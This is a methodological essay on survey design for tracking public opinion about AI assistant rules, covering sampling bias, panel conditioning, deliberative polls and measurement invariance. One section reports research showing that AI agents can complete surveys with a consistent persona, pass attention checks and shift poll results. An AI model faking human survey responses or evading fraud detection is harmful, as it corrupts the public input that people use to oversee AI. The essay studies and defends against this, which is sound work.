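For the Global Dialogues, Prolific divided the world into regions and gave each a quota in proportion to its population. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study on Prolific's website, gives the example of Southeast Asia, which has 8.5% of the world's people and 8.5% of the sample. Prolific also set quotas by sex and country in regions where it had many members, but let anyone in the region join on a first-come, first-served basis where it had few. If a group filled slowly, staff advertised the study again or sent people direct messages.

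This procedure favours people who are often online and lets the mix of countries within a region change from round to round. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, measured the result for the Collective Intelligence Project. The index is one minus the share of the sample that would have to move to another group to match the world's population. Over seven rounds, it averaged 0.99 for gender but only 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age. Even a perfectly allocated sample of 1,000 could score no more than 0.79, because there are 2,699 such combinations. Weighting the sample to match the population's shares in these combinations would reduce its precision to that of about 189 people on average, and between 136 and 233 depending on the round.

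The index for continents fell from 0.88 in the fourth round to 0.77 in the fifth, so at least 11% of the sample must have shifted between continents. If those continents differed by 20 percentage points on a question, the shift alone could move the overall result by about two points. Analysts can correct for this by weighting each round to the same continental shares. But Hadfield points out that even a sample with a high score can be biased if the people who take part are unusual for their group.

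OpenAI required participants to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. About a third lived in the United States. The company acknowledges that its English requirement and other criteria introduced selection bias, but its announcement does not name the platform or company that supplied the participants. If a second survey dropped the language requirement, it would reach people the first excluded, and its results might differ for that reason alone.

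### Meng's identity

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact expression for the error of a sample's unweighted average, whether or not the sample is random. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes its three components:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between taking part and the answer across the whole population, f is the share of the population that takes part, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, which is 0.5 when half the population agrees.

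With 52,000 respondents from a population of about 270 million, roughly the numbers for the Public Record, the square root is about 72, and a correlation of 0.001 gives an error of 0.001 × 72 × 0.5, or 3.6 percentage points. This is an illustration and not an estimate of the Public Record's error, because nobody knows the correlation for that survey and Anthropic also weights its results.

When so few people take part, even a correlation of 0.001 reflects a noticeable difference in willingness to do so. In the illustration, about 206 of every million supporters answer the survey and 179 of every million opponents, so supporters are about 15% more likely to take part. A random sample of just 193 people would typically produce the same error of 3.6 points. A huge biased sample has a narrow margin of error, which makes its result look trustworthy. Meng calls this the big data paradox. *The Persistent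 Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found a related pattern in a poll for the 2024 US presidential election, where states with bigger samples had bigger errors in Donald Trump's share of the vote.

Researchers can calculate ρ only when they know the true answer, and *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) calculates it for vaccination rates. There is no official record of how many people want an AI assistant to refuse widely condemned requests. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, add that the identity applies only to estimates of a population figure and leaves out measurement error. They were defending a very large COVID-19 survey, which they believed had served its intended purposes well despite its bias.

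A constant bias cancels out of the trend, as it does in election polls, but a changing one does not. Let p be the true share of supporters and k the number of times as likely they are to take part as opponents. The survey will then find

observed share = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If true support is 54% and k is 1.28 in both rounds, the survey shows 60% both times. If k instead rises from 1 to 1.28, the survey shows the whole six-point shift of the invented example, although nobody has changed their mind. When opinion is evenly divided, even a rise from 1 to 1.05 adds 1.2 points, the smallest change that two rounds of the Public Record could reliably detect nationally. A panel company could raise k that much just by advertising for new members on a technology website.

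### Checking opt-in samples against known facts

*Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (Mercer and Lau, 2023), a Pew study, tested three opt-in samples and three probability panels, each with about 5,000 Americans. It compared their answers with 28 facts from government sources, such as how many people have a job or receive food stamps. The table gives the average errors in percentage points and the share of respondents who said "yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions. The errors for the two subgroups cover 25 of the 28 facts.

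| Group | Error, opt-in | Error, probability | Mostly "yes", opt-in | Mostly "yes", probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 5.8 | 2.6 | 8% | 1–2% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 11.2 | 3.6 | 15% | 1–2% |
| Hispanic adults | 10.8 | 3.6 | 19% | 1–2% |

Pew Research Center reports that the opt-in samples overestimated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 percentage points and underestimated the share who had worked for pay in the past week by 12. Pew attributes much of the error to "bogus respondents", who make little effort to answer truthfully and usually say yes. Better weighting does not seem to be enough to correct this, since Pew had already weighted all six samples on 12 variables, including internet use, religion and partisanship.

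The probability panels did worse on one question. They overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within one point. People who vote and volunteer are evidently more willing to join a probability panel, and they may also have stronger views on regulating AI. The comparison dates from 2021 and concerns facts about people's lives, so the errors for opinions about AI could be larger or smaller. Pew withheld the companies' names, so nobody can attribute a particular error to YouGov or Prolific.

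Bogus respondents can create a trend in a consultation that asks people to agree or disagree with statements. If a share s of the answers are false, a is the share of false answers that agree, and p is the share of real ones that do, the false answers move the total by

s × (a − p)

If 8% of respondents agree with everything and 54% of the rest agree with a statement, measured support is about 58%, which is 3.7 points too high. If the panel company removes the 8% before the next round, support falls to 54%, and better data look like a change in public opinion. Organisers can identify some of these respondents by including a statement and its opposite, since nobody should agree with both.

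### People who take surveys for money

The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global industry of people who fill in surveys for money. The researcher Litman found groups that exchange advice on getting into surveys, and posts selling worker accounts for Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English. A consultation may count such a person as an Ohio resident and give their answers extra weight if it has too few respondents from Ohio.

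Even honest participants who take many surveys learn to recognise questions that test their attention, and they may have answered so many surveys about AI that their views are no longer typical. Replacing them with newcomers also carries risks. *From WEIRD to GREAT?* compared platforms on several aspects of data quality, including participants' unfamiliarity with research. People on two platforms that recruit outside the West failed attention checks more often than those on mostly Western platforms such as Prolific and MTurk. An organiser that adds countries to its second round could therefore get a larger share of careless answers as well as new opinions.

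### Machine-written answers

Some people answer surveys themselves but have a chatbot write their comments. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed around 800 people on Prolific for *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*. Of those surveyed, 34% said they had used language models to help answer open-ended questions. The researchers also compared machine-written text with human replies from three studies that predate ChatGPT. The machine-written replies were more alike and more positive, especially when they described social groups. If more participants use chatbots in a second round, the public may therefore seem kinder and less divided than before.

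Software can also complete the whole survey. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed in PNAS that an AI agent could give coherent answers, keep up a consistent persona and pass nearly all the standard checks. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), between 10 and 52 such responses would have changed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 election. So few were needed because the race was close. If 54% of 1,000 real respondents agreed with a statement, adding 52 automated responses that all agreed would raise agreement by 2.3 points.

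Westwood showed that the fraud was possible, but not how common it was. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a survey from a link does not show that an agent can join a panel, build up a credible history there and escape the company's monitoring. They also criticise Westwood for withholding his code. PNAS rejected their reply. They disclose that one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

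Two later studies looked for automated answers on real platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that one, a preprint funded by Prolific, flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and around 16% of 400 from MTurk. Westwood objected that outsiders could not check Prolific's detection tool. In the other study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people they met in person. They then applied the five tests that caught many agents but hardly any humans to seven platforms.

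| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate was not significantly higher than the rate among people tested in person, which is reassuring for the Global Dialogues. YouGov was not among the seven. The tests may also flag people who look up answers or paste in text, so these rates are not a count of AI agents. This may explain some of the gap between the two studies. Some of it may also arise because the Prolific study used only people with high approval ratings. Both studies suggest that the choice of platform matters a great deal.

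Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Flagged respondents gave an average rating of 2.47 and the others 1.04, with higher numbers meaning more ethical. On MTurk, removing the flagged responses lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly higher than the average for people tested in person. The flagged answers may still be sincere, however, because someone who uses AI to complete surveys may see nothing wrong with it.

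Suppose that automated answers make up 5% of the second round in the invented example, and that 90% of them agree with the statement. Of the 950 real respondents, 513 agree, still 54%. Adding the 45 automated answers that agree brings the total to 558 of 1,000, or about 56%. That increase is about a third of the observed shift to 60%. To produce the whole shift, about one in six answers would have to be automated.

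A constant share of automated answers could also distort the trend. If the agents switched to a new model that agreed only 30% of the time, overall agreement would fall from about 56% to 53% with no change in the number of agents or in anyone's values. Developers also train their models to follow particular rules, so agents whose answers favour those rules could make the public seem to endorse what the developer has already decided.

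### Which remedies help

Probability panels reduce selection bias, but they cost more and none covers the whole world. Hadfield notes that there is no complete list of the world's population to draw a random sample from. Within one country, a developer can keep a large opt-in survey and also put its core questions to a small probability sample in each round. If support rises by six points in the opt-in survey but by one point in the probability sample, the opt-in survey's bias may have changed. But with 1,000 people in each probability sample, a gap this large could easily be due to chance.

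Identity checks deal with duplicate accounts and false locations and make AI agents more expensive to run, but they cannot make volunteers typical of the public. Zhang and colleagues had an expert who knew all their tests build an agent, and the tests never detected it. However, the agent cost $6.23 per survey, more than the $1 participants earned. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that this financial deterrent will weaken as AI gets cheaper. They also warn that people with reason to avoid registration, such as undocumented workers and political minorities, may refuse strict checks like biometric identification. An organiser that introduced such checks between rounds would therefore lose some real participants as well as fake ones.

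Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the detection tests regularly so that agents cannot prepare for them. But a stricter test removes more respondents, which can shift the results. An organiser can run the old and new tests together for one round and calculate the results with each. It should also keep the flagged answers so it can later apply the same rule to both rounds.

Questions with known answers are an inexpensive way to detect a change in bias. If a survey overestimates food stamp use by 16 points in one round and by 6 in the next, the second round probably had fewer bogus respondents, and agreement with other statements may have fallen for the same reason. The check works only if the organiser leaves these questions out of the weighting, because weighting on them would force the results to match the known figures. It also requires several questions, since Pew's opt-in samples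 were accurate on how people had voted in 2020 but far off on government benefits. Even a sample that passed every factual check could contain too many people who are enthusiastic about AI.

Keeping the same vendor and quotas in every round costs little and cancels whatever part of the bias stays constant, but the panel can still change. An aggregator can change its suppliers, and Prolific added new countries for the Global Dialogues. Organisers should ask the vendor to report where respondents came from and how it invited them. Sometimes organisers have to change vendors, and MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. If the old vendor is still available, the organiser can run a bridge by recruiting half of the next round from each vendor.

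## Effects of consulting the same people again

An organiser can question new people in every round or return to those who answered before. Returning to the same people shows how individuals change, but it creates two problems. The first is panel conditioning, where taking part once may change how people answer the next time. The second is selective drop-out, where the people who leave hold different views from those who stay. Either can be mistaken for a change in public opinion.

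### What re-interviews add

Suppose agreement with a rule rises from 54% to 60%. Perhaps 6% of people started agreeing with it, or perhaps 20% started and 14% stopped. An organiser who uses separate samples cannot tell which happened, but one who asks the same people twice can count the changes in each direction, though some of these will be random. Asking the same people also makes the estimate of the overall shift more precise.

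A third interview helps separate lasting changes from temporary errors. Vaisey and Kiley (2021) tested 183 questions from the General Social Survey's 2006 to 2014 panels for lasting change. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change in individuals, and most of the others showed only weak signs.

Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2025) point out in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data* that earlier studies that re-interviewed the same people still could not show whether many of them had changed a little or a few had changed a lot.

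### How a first interview can change later answers

Someone who had never considered whether an AI assistant should refuse a lawful request may keep thinking about it after the survey, or discuss it with friends. If they form a new conviction and keep it, the change in their values is real. But the rest of the public didn't take the survey, so this isn't evidence that the public's values have changed.

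Patrick Sturgis and colleagues proposed in 2009 that answering survey questions prompts people to reflect, which makes their attitudes firmer and more consistent. Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas (2024), in *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes*, tested this over four waves of an Australian panel and found little support. Of five sets of questions, each about a different attitude, two became better measures over time, two did not change and one became worse. On 33 individual questions, people were almost as likely to become less consistent as more consistent.

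People may also look up things they did not know when first asked. *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys* (Halpern-Manners, 2013) reports that 65.6% of returning respondents in the 2008 General Social Survey correctly answered a question about antibiotics, compared with 59.4% of newcomers. Returning respondents also scored 4 to 5 percentage points higher on questions about radioactivity, plate tectonics and electrons, though none of the four differences is statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. In an AI consultation, returning respondents might read up on what AI assistants can do, and their beliefs would then change more than the public's.

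People can also become less likely to answer "don't know" when they are interviewed again. Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel (2013), in *Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions*, found that novices answered "don't know" significantly more often than experienced respondents, but found no systematic effect on the preferences people expressed. Even so, a drop in "don't know" answers can change the overall level of agreement. Suppose 10% of people answer "don't know" in the first round and 60% of the rest agree, so 54% agree overall. If only 5% answer "don't know" in the second round and the rest divide as before, agreement rises to 57%.

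Memory can instead hide real change when people repeat the first answer they gave. But an identical answer does not prove that they remembered it. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), who studied recall after four months, note that the person's view may have stayed the same.

Some people learn which answers bring more questions. NORC warns that experienced panel members may say "no" when they expect a "yes" to lengthen the survey. If a consultation asks people whether they use AI and then asks users ten more questions, reported AI use may fall in the second round. The organiser can remove this incentive by asking non-users ten other questions.

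### Evidence from three large panels

Researchers must separate conditioning from drop-out to measure it, and the General Social Survey let them do this. *An Analysis of Panel Attrition and Panel Change* (Smith and Son, 2010) describes the survey's rotating panel, in which each round combined about 2,000 new people with others answering for the second or third time.

Halpern-Manners compared the people who returned from 2006 with only those new respondents of 2008 who took part again in 2010. Including everyone new in 2008 would have been misleading, because the 2006 group had already lost its least willing members. This left 1,581 people answering for the first time in 2008 and 1,536 answering for the second time, and everyone in both groups had returned at least once.

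The two groups answered 35 of 297 questions differently at the 5% significance level, compared with about 15 expected by chance. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 10 differences remained at the 5% level and 18 at the 10% level. The table shows some of those 18.

| Answer in 2008 | First interview | Second interview |
|---|---|---|
| Current public assistance for Black Americans is about right | 43.6% | 53.5% |
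| People have a right to make hateful speeches in public | 60.8% | 67.1% |
| Sex before marriage is always or almost always wrong | 30.8% | 34.9% |
| Refused to give information about their phone | 7.9% | 1.2% |
| Divorced or widowed | 21.6% | 25.9% |

As a check, Halpern-Manners compared the groups on 19 questions that neither had seen before. No significant differences remained after correction, so the groups were probably similar to begin with.

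The row on divorce and widowhood is a reason for some doubt. Returning respondents may have been readier to report a divorce, but the newcomers had to be alive and willing to answer in 2010, while the returning respondents had to be so only in 2008. People who died between those years could therefore appear only among the returning respondents, which might explain some of the extra widows and widowers. The ten-point gap on public assistance is harder to explain this way. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, conclude that conditioning affects at least some of the survey's questions.

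Pew Research Center reached a more reassuring conclusion about its American Trends Panel, whose members take about two surveys a month. *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (Amaya, Hatley and Lau, 2021) describes an experiment that began with a survey on news habits in November 2019. Pew then asked 1,000 randomly chosen members no more questions about news for 11 months, and invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys on the subject. In August 2020, both groups and a set of new recruits answered some of the original questions.

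In the group frequently asked about politics, 50% said they followed government and public affairs most of the time, compared with 57% of the rarely asked group. The researchers had feared that frequent questions would make people more interested in politics. Among new recruits, 24% said they discussed politics nearly every day, compared with 18% of the rarely asked group.

Amaya and colleagues think the lower figures reflect more honest answers, because people come to trust the survey organisation, though they concede that tiredness could also explain them. Which explanation is right hardly matters for a trend, because even if honest answers replace exaggerated ones between two rounds, the figure falls seven points without any change in behaviour.

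Party identification, by contrast, did not vary significantly with time on the panel in any of 20 comparisons. Most Americans have probably thought about their party for years, but many have only recently begun to form opinions about AI, so attitudes to AI may be easier to influence.

In *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency*, Cornesse, Blom and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 5,598 members of a German panel to weekly surveys about COVID-19 for 16 weeks, while 799 others continued with a general survey every other month. The extra surveys had only minor effects, and only on questions directly related to the COVID-19 study. This is reassuring for panels that cover many subjects, but less so for AI consultations, which ask about the same subject every time.

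No published study seems to have tested for panel conditioning in attitudes to AI. Pew could do so by comparing how newer and longer-serving members of its panel answered the AI questions it asked in June 2025, which appear in the questionnaire in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 173* (2025).

The Annenberg survey of attitudes to AI is less suitable for measuring this effect because only 79 of the 1,320 people in its summer round had not answered in spring. The gap between these new respondents and the others would have to exceed 11 percentage points to be statistically significant, even before accounting for weighting. Conditioning might still help explain the odd fall in reported AI use between those rounds, because frequent questioning also lowered reports of everyday habits in Pew's experiment.

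### Who does not come back

Drop-out varies widely between panels. About 93% of Annenberg's spring respondents answered again in summer. By the fifth wave of a British panel on the pandemic, researchers could re-interview only 57% of the original 2,025 members, according to *Tracking the psychological and socio‐economic impact of the COVID‐19 pandemic*. Younger people, city dwellers and people with probable depression or anxiety dropped out at higher rates. In *The Spanish Political Attitudes Panel (12 waves)*, younger and less educated people were also more likely to drop out, but interest in politics seemed to make no difference.

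The British researchers used weights to restore the original mix of ages, incomes and household types almost exactly. As in opt-in samples, such weights cannot correct for differences of opinion within a demographic group. The organiser of a panel can at least look for this problem by comparing the first-round answers of the people who left with those of the people who stayed.

Conditioning is hard to measure without fresh respondents for comparison. The Austrian panel described in *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024* had no independent samples, so the researchers tested whether people who had completed more waves gave worse answers, for example by failing attention checks. But people who stay for as many as 23 waves may have been unusually careful from the start.

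### Comparing returning and fresh respondents

The remedy is to recruit some new people in the second round, in the same way as in the first, and give them the same questions as the returning respondents. Let a1 be the share who agree in the first round, r2 the share of returning respondents who agree in the second, and f2 the share of fresh respondents who agree in the second. The organiser first weights each group to the same population figures. Then

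candidate change in the population = f2 − a1

conditioning and remaining drop-out = r2 − f2

In an invented case, 54% of respondents agree in the first round. In the second, 62% of returning respondents and 57% of fresh respondents agree. An organiser who looked only at returning respondents would report a rise of eight points. The gap between the two groups suggests that five of those points (62 − 57) come from conditioning or selective drop-out. The other three (57 − 54) may reflect a change in the population's values, but they could also come from new beliefs or, with samples of 1,000, from chance.

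A rotating panel lets the organiser split the five points. After the third round, the organiser identifies the people who first took part in round two and came back, then looks up their round-two answers.

| Respondents | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the first sample | 54% | – |
| Members of the first sample who returned in round two | 56% | 62% |
| Everyone in the fresh sample | – | 57% |
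| Members of the fresh sample who returned in round three | – | 59% |

Members of the fresh sample who later came back were already two points more favourable than the full fresh sample (59 − 57), which is the effect of selective drop-out. The other three points (62 − 59) are the effect of conditioning, because both groups were willing to return and differ only in whether they had answered before. In the first round, the people who returned for round two had also been two points above the full sample (56 − 54), which supports the drop-out estimate.

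The method assumes that similar people drop out each time. If a scandal led AI's critics to leave the panel between the second and third rounds but not before, the two groups would no longer match. The method also needs large samples, with about 4,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a conditioning effect of three percentage points on one question. Smaller consultations can look for a pattern across all their core questions, as Halpern-Manners did.

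From the third round on, the organiser can also compare people at the same stage, matching newcomers with the previous round's newcomers and second-time respondents with those from the round before. The effects of conditioning and drop-out then cancel out, as long as they stay constant from round to round. The panels that the Collective Intelligence Project announced for 2026 could use this design if they add new respondents every round.

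### Consultations that set out to change minds

Some consultations, such as the deliberative polls developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, try to change people's answers. A sample of the public answers a survey, reads a briefing, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University used this method in a forum where about 1,500 people from four countries discussed AI chatbots.

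Supporters of deliberation argue that developers should want considered opinions. Few people know how an AI assistant comes to refuse a request, so their first answers may rest on a misunderstanding that ten minutes of explanation would correct.

Critics argue that participants no longer represent the public once they have spent hours on a subject that most people have hardly thought about. A rule that only the participants support may seem arbitrary to the millions of people it affects. The organiser also chooses the briefing and the experts, so a developer that runs its own consultation could steer the discussion of its products.

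If the briefing is fair, considered opinion seems the better guide to what a rule should be, while ordinary opinion better indicates whether people will accept it. Each kind of opinion has its own trend. Suppose two deliberative polls a year apart, with new participants each time, produce these invented results.

| Round | Agree before deliberation | Agree after deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| One | 54% | 63% |
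| Two | 55% | 66% |

Comparing the answers given before each deliberation shows how the public has changed (a rise of one point), and comparing those given after each deliberation shows how considered opinion has changed (a rise of three). Comparing answers from before the first deliberation with answers from after the second would give a rise of 12 points, but 11 of those arose during the second deliberation.

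Organisers can compare considered opinions between rounds only if the briefing, the experts and the discussion time stay much the same. When AI has changed so much that the briefing needs rewriting, they can estimate the effect of the new version by giving the old one, if it is still accurate, to a random half of the discussion groups.

Asking people before they deliberate might influence their later answers. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) used six political science experiments with 13,163 people to test designs that ask the same question twice, and they favour such designs for most purposes. An organiser can check for this effect by having some recruits answer twice without deliberating. Their answers also show whether news during the consultation changed people's minds.

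Inviting the first round's participants back a year later shows whether the effect of deliberation lasts. If 63% of them still agree, many have probably changed their minds permanently, but support among people who never took part may still be close to 54%.

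## Testing whether a value scale still measures the same thing

A question can come to measure something different even if the organiser keeps the wording, platform and respondents the same. Organisers can guard against this by measuring each value with several statements and averaging the answers into a scale. If answers to the statements change differently between rounds, the scale may no longer measure the same thing. Measurement invariance means that people who hold a value equally strongly have the same expected answers in every round.

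### The measurement model

Nobody can observe a value directly, so researchers infer it from answers. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, set out the standard model. For each statement,

answer = intercept + loading × underlying value + error

The intercept is the average answer of people whose underlying value is zero, where zero is the average value in the first round. The loading is how many points the answer rises when the value rises by one unit, here one standard deviation. The error covers everything else, including the temporary errors that lower reliability.

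Suppose a developer wants to know how much restraint the public expects of AI assistants. In each round, it asks 1,000 people to rate four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Between the rounds, the news covers a crime that a chatbot's maker could have reported. Nobody's underlying wish for restraint changes, but the intercept of the statement about reporting rises from 4.0 to 4.8.

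| An AI assistant should ... | Loading | Round one | Round two | Round two if the value itself had risen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuse legal requests that most people find morally wrong | 1.0 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.45 |
| warn users when a request could hurt someone | 0.8 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.20 |
| ask about the purpose of suspicious requests | 0.8 | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.60 |
| report users who seem to be planning a crime | 0.6 | 4.00 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
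| Scale average | | 4.40 | 4.60 | 4.60 |

The scale average rose by 0.2 points, but three statements did not move. A real rise of a quarter of a standard deviation would have moved every statement in proportion to its loading, as the last column shows. A developer who looked only at the average would report a clear rise in the wish for restraint, because 0.2 points is about 4.5 times the standard error if each answer's error has a standard deviation of 1.2.

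People may still have come to think that assistants should report crimes, so the rise on the reporting statement is not necessarily an artefact. A developer with a rule on reporting should take an interest in it, but it would be a mistake to treat the rise as a general wish for restraint and make the assistant refuse more requests.

### Three levels of invariance

Researchers distinguish three main levels of invariance, each of which includes the conditions of the one above it in the table.

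| Level | What is the same in every round | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements reflect the value | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the value goes with other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Also the average level of the value |

Equal loadings are not enough for comparing averages. In the invented example, the loadings never changed, so the developer could have compared how strongly restraint was related to age in each round. Comparing the averages would also have required dealing with the reporting statement.

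### Testing several rounds

To test invariance, a researcher fits a series of models to the data from all the rounds:

1. Let every round have its own loadings and intercepts, and check that the model fits.
2. Require equal loadings and check how much worse the fit becomes.
3. Require equal intercepts as well and check again.

The chi-square test, the traditional measure of fit, is so sensitive to sample size that it rejects models over trivial differences in large surveys. Researchers therefore often use the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better a model fits than one in which the statements are unrelated. A perfect fit scores 1. Gordon Cheung and Roger Rensvold proposed in 2002 accepting a fall in CFI of up to 0.01 between steps. Fang Fang Chen's 2007 guidelines also limit the rise in the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), a measure of misfit, to 0.015.

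In the invented example, requiring equal intercepts produces a compromise estimate that restraint rose by about 0.18 standard deviations, which would imply small rises on all four statements. CFI falls from about 1 to about 0.8, a drop the developer can hardly miss.

A scale can pass the usual test and still produce a statistically significant shift that is not caused by a change in the underlying value. If the reporting intercept had risen by only 0.17 points, CFI would have fallen by just under 0.01 and the scale would have passed. The scale average would still have risen by 0.04 points, which is about one standard error with 1,000 people per round but about seven with 52,000, as in the Public Record. The developer can guard against this by calculating how far the remaining differences in intercepts could move the average.

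Researchers also apply the thresholds flexibly. *Personal Recovery in the General Population* accepts a fall in CFI of 0.011 because other measures of fit looked good, and *The Longitudinal Association Between Disability and Loneliness Among Older Adults in China* allows up to 0.02. An organiser who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can probably find one that the scale passes, so organisers should choose it beforehand.

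Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, objects that researchers often neglect to test the starting model properly. Equal loadings across rounds mean little if a single underlying value does not explain the answers within one round. Similarly, a small fall in CFI is poor evidence that a scale is stable if the model never fitted well.

### When some statements fail

Researchers use modification indices to find the statements responsible for a failure. Each index estimates how much chi-square would fall if the researcher lifted one of the equality requirements (Cheung, 2025). In the example, the equality requirement on the reporting intercept would have the largest index. Once the developer lets that intercept differ between rounds, the model fits again and the estimated change in restraint is zero.

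Under partial invariance, only some statements keep the same loading and intercept between consultations. A common rule requires at least two such statements. A few studies have found this insufficient, but Leitgöb and colleagues cite more recent simulations in which partial invariance worked well under various conditions.

Its weakness is that someone has to decide which statements changed. Suppose the average scores for the statements about refusing and warning stay the same, while the average for the one about purpose rises by 0.4 points and the one about reporting by 0.3. Restraint may be unchanged, and the intercepts for purpose and reporting may have risen. Or restraint may have risen by half a standard deviation, which would produce exactly those two rises, while the intercepts for refusing and warning fell by 0.5 and 0.4 points. Both explanations fit the averages equally well, and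 both leave two intercepts unchanged. The developer needs other evidence to choose between them, such as news that plausibly affected one pair of statements and not the other.

Bayesian approximate invariance is an alternative to testing statements one by one. It allows every loading and intercept to differ between rounds, but assumes that the differences are small and centred on zero. If the assumed variance is 0.01, about 95% of the differences should be within 0.2 of zero. The method works well when there are many small differences that cancel out, but it works poorly when there is one large difference, because it pulls the deviant intercept towards the others and distorts them in turn.

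The alignment method starts from the model in which every round has its own loadings and intercepts. It then chooses the average and spread of the value in each round so that most loadings and intercepts nearly agree and only a few differ clearly. Leitgöb and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the method works when fewer than 20% of the loadings and intercepts differ, though it has also worked when half did. It saves a lot of work in a long series of rounds, but it always selects the solution with few clear differences. If opinion on most of the statements changed for separate reasons, alignment may therefore count those changes as a change in the underlying value.

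None of these methods explains why a statement changed. To find out, organisers can use web probing, where they follow a question with another about how the respondent understood it. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a study in which researchers asked 3,695 people in six countries about civil disobedience. Respondents in Canada and the United States associated the term with violence, while those in the other four countries did not. Organisers of an AI consultation could ask in every round what people understood by "suspicious requests".

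### Ordinal answers and returning respondents

The model treats answers as points on a continuous scale, but respondents choose from a few categories. Researchers can instead assume that each person has a continuous leaning and picks a higher category when that leaning passes a threshold. They then require equal thresholds across rounds instead of equal intercepts. Treating answers as continuous usually introduces little error when a question has five or more categories and the answers do not cluster at one end, but questions with only "agree" and "disagree" need the threshold version.

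The number of response categories also has to stay the same. In experiments that Leitgöb and colleagues review, scales with 5, 7 and 11 points failed the test of whether they measured the same thing, even though the statements were identical.

If the same people answer in every round, their errors on a given statement are likely to be correlated across rounds. Someone who dislikes informing on people will rate the reporting statement lower in every round than their general wish for restraint predicts. The model has to allow for these correlations, or it will fit poorly even if the scale is invariant. With separate samples, researchers can set the correlations to zero.

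### Response shift

Health researchers face a similar problem because illness can change how people judge their own lives. They call this response shift, a term from education research. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term to Howard and colleagues, who in 1979 evaluated a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although interviews suggested that the programme had helped. The researchers suspected that participants had begun to judge themselves by a different standard.

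Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz distinguished three kinds of response shift in 1999, and in 2005 Frans Oort linked each to a part of the measurement model. The AI examples below are invented.

| Kind | What changes | Where it appears in the model | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The standard for choosing an answer | Intercepts, or the size of the errors | People reserve "strongly agree" for more serious cases than before |
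| Reprioritisation | How much each part of a concept counts | Loadings | People judge an assistant more by its honesty and less by its speed |
| Reconceptualisation | What the concept includes | Which statements belong together | "Harm" comes to include emotional dependence on a chatbot |

*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* illustrates recalibration with an imagined patient who rates his pain as 8 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he thinks the first score should have been 6, so by his new standard the pain improved by one point, not three.

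Howard and colleagues proposed a "then-test", in which people rate their present state and then, by the same standard, their earlier one. *Item response theory and factor analysis* applied it to 381 breast cancer patients and found significant recalibration on 11 of 22 aspects of quality of life after six months. But the then-test relies on memory, and people may adjust their recollections to suit their present views. For an AI consultation, I would trust a then-test less than a comparison of several statements.

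Oort also devised a formula that divides the change in a statement's average into three parts:

change in average = change in intercept + (change in loading × new value) + (old loading × change in value)

A change in a statement's average score can combine recalibration (a change in the statement's intercept), reprioritisation (a change in its loading) and true change in the underlying value. Suppose a statement's average rises from 4.2 to 4.8, its intercept from 4.2 to 4.32 and its loading from 1.0 to 1.2, while the average underlying value rises from 0 to 0.4. Recalibration then accounts for 0.12 points of the increase, reprioritisation for 0.08 and true change for 0.40. The split between recalibration and reprioritisation depends on where the researcher places zero on the value scale, but the estimate of true change does not. That estimate requires at least one statement that works the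 same way in both rounds.

### Reprioritisation as a change of values

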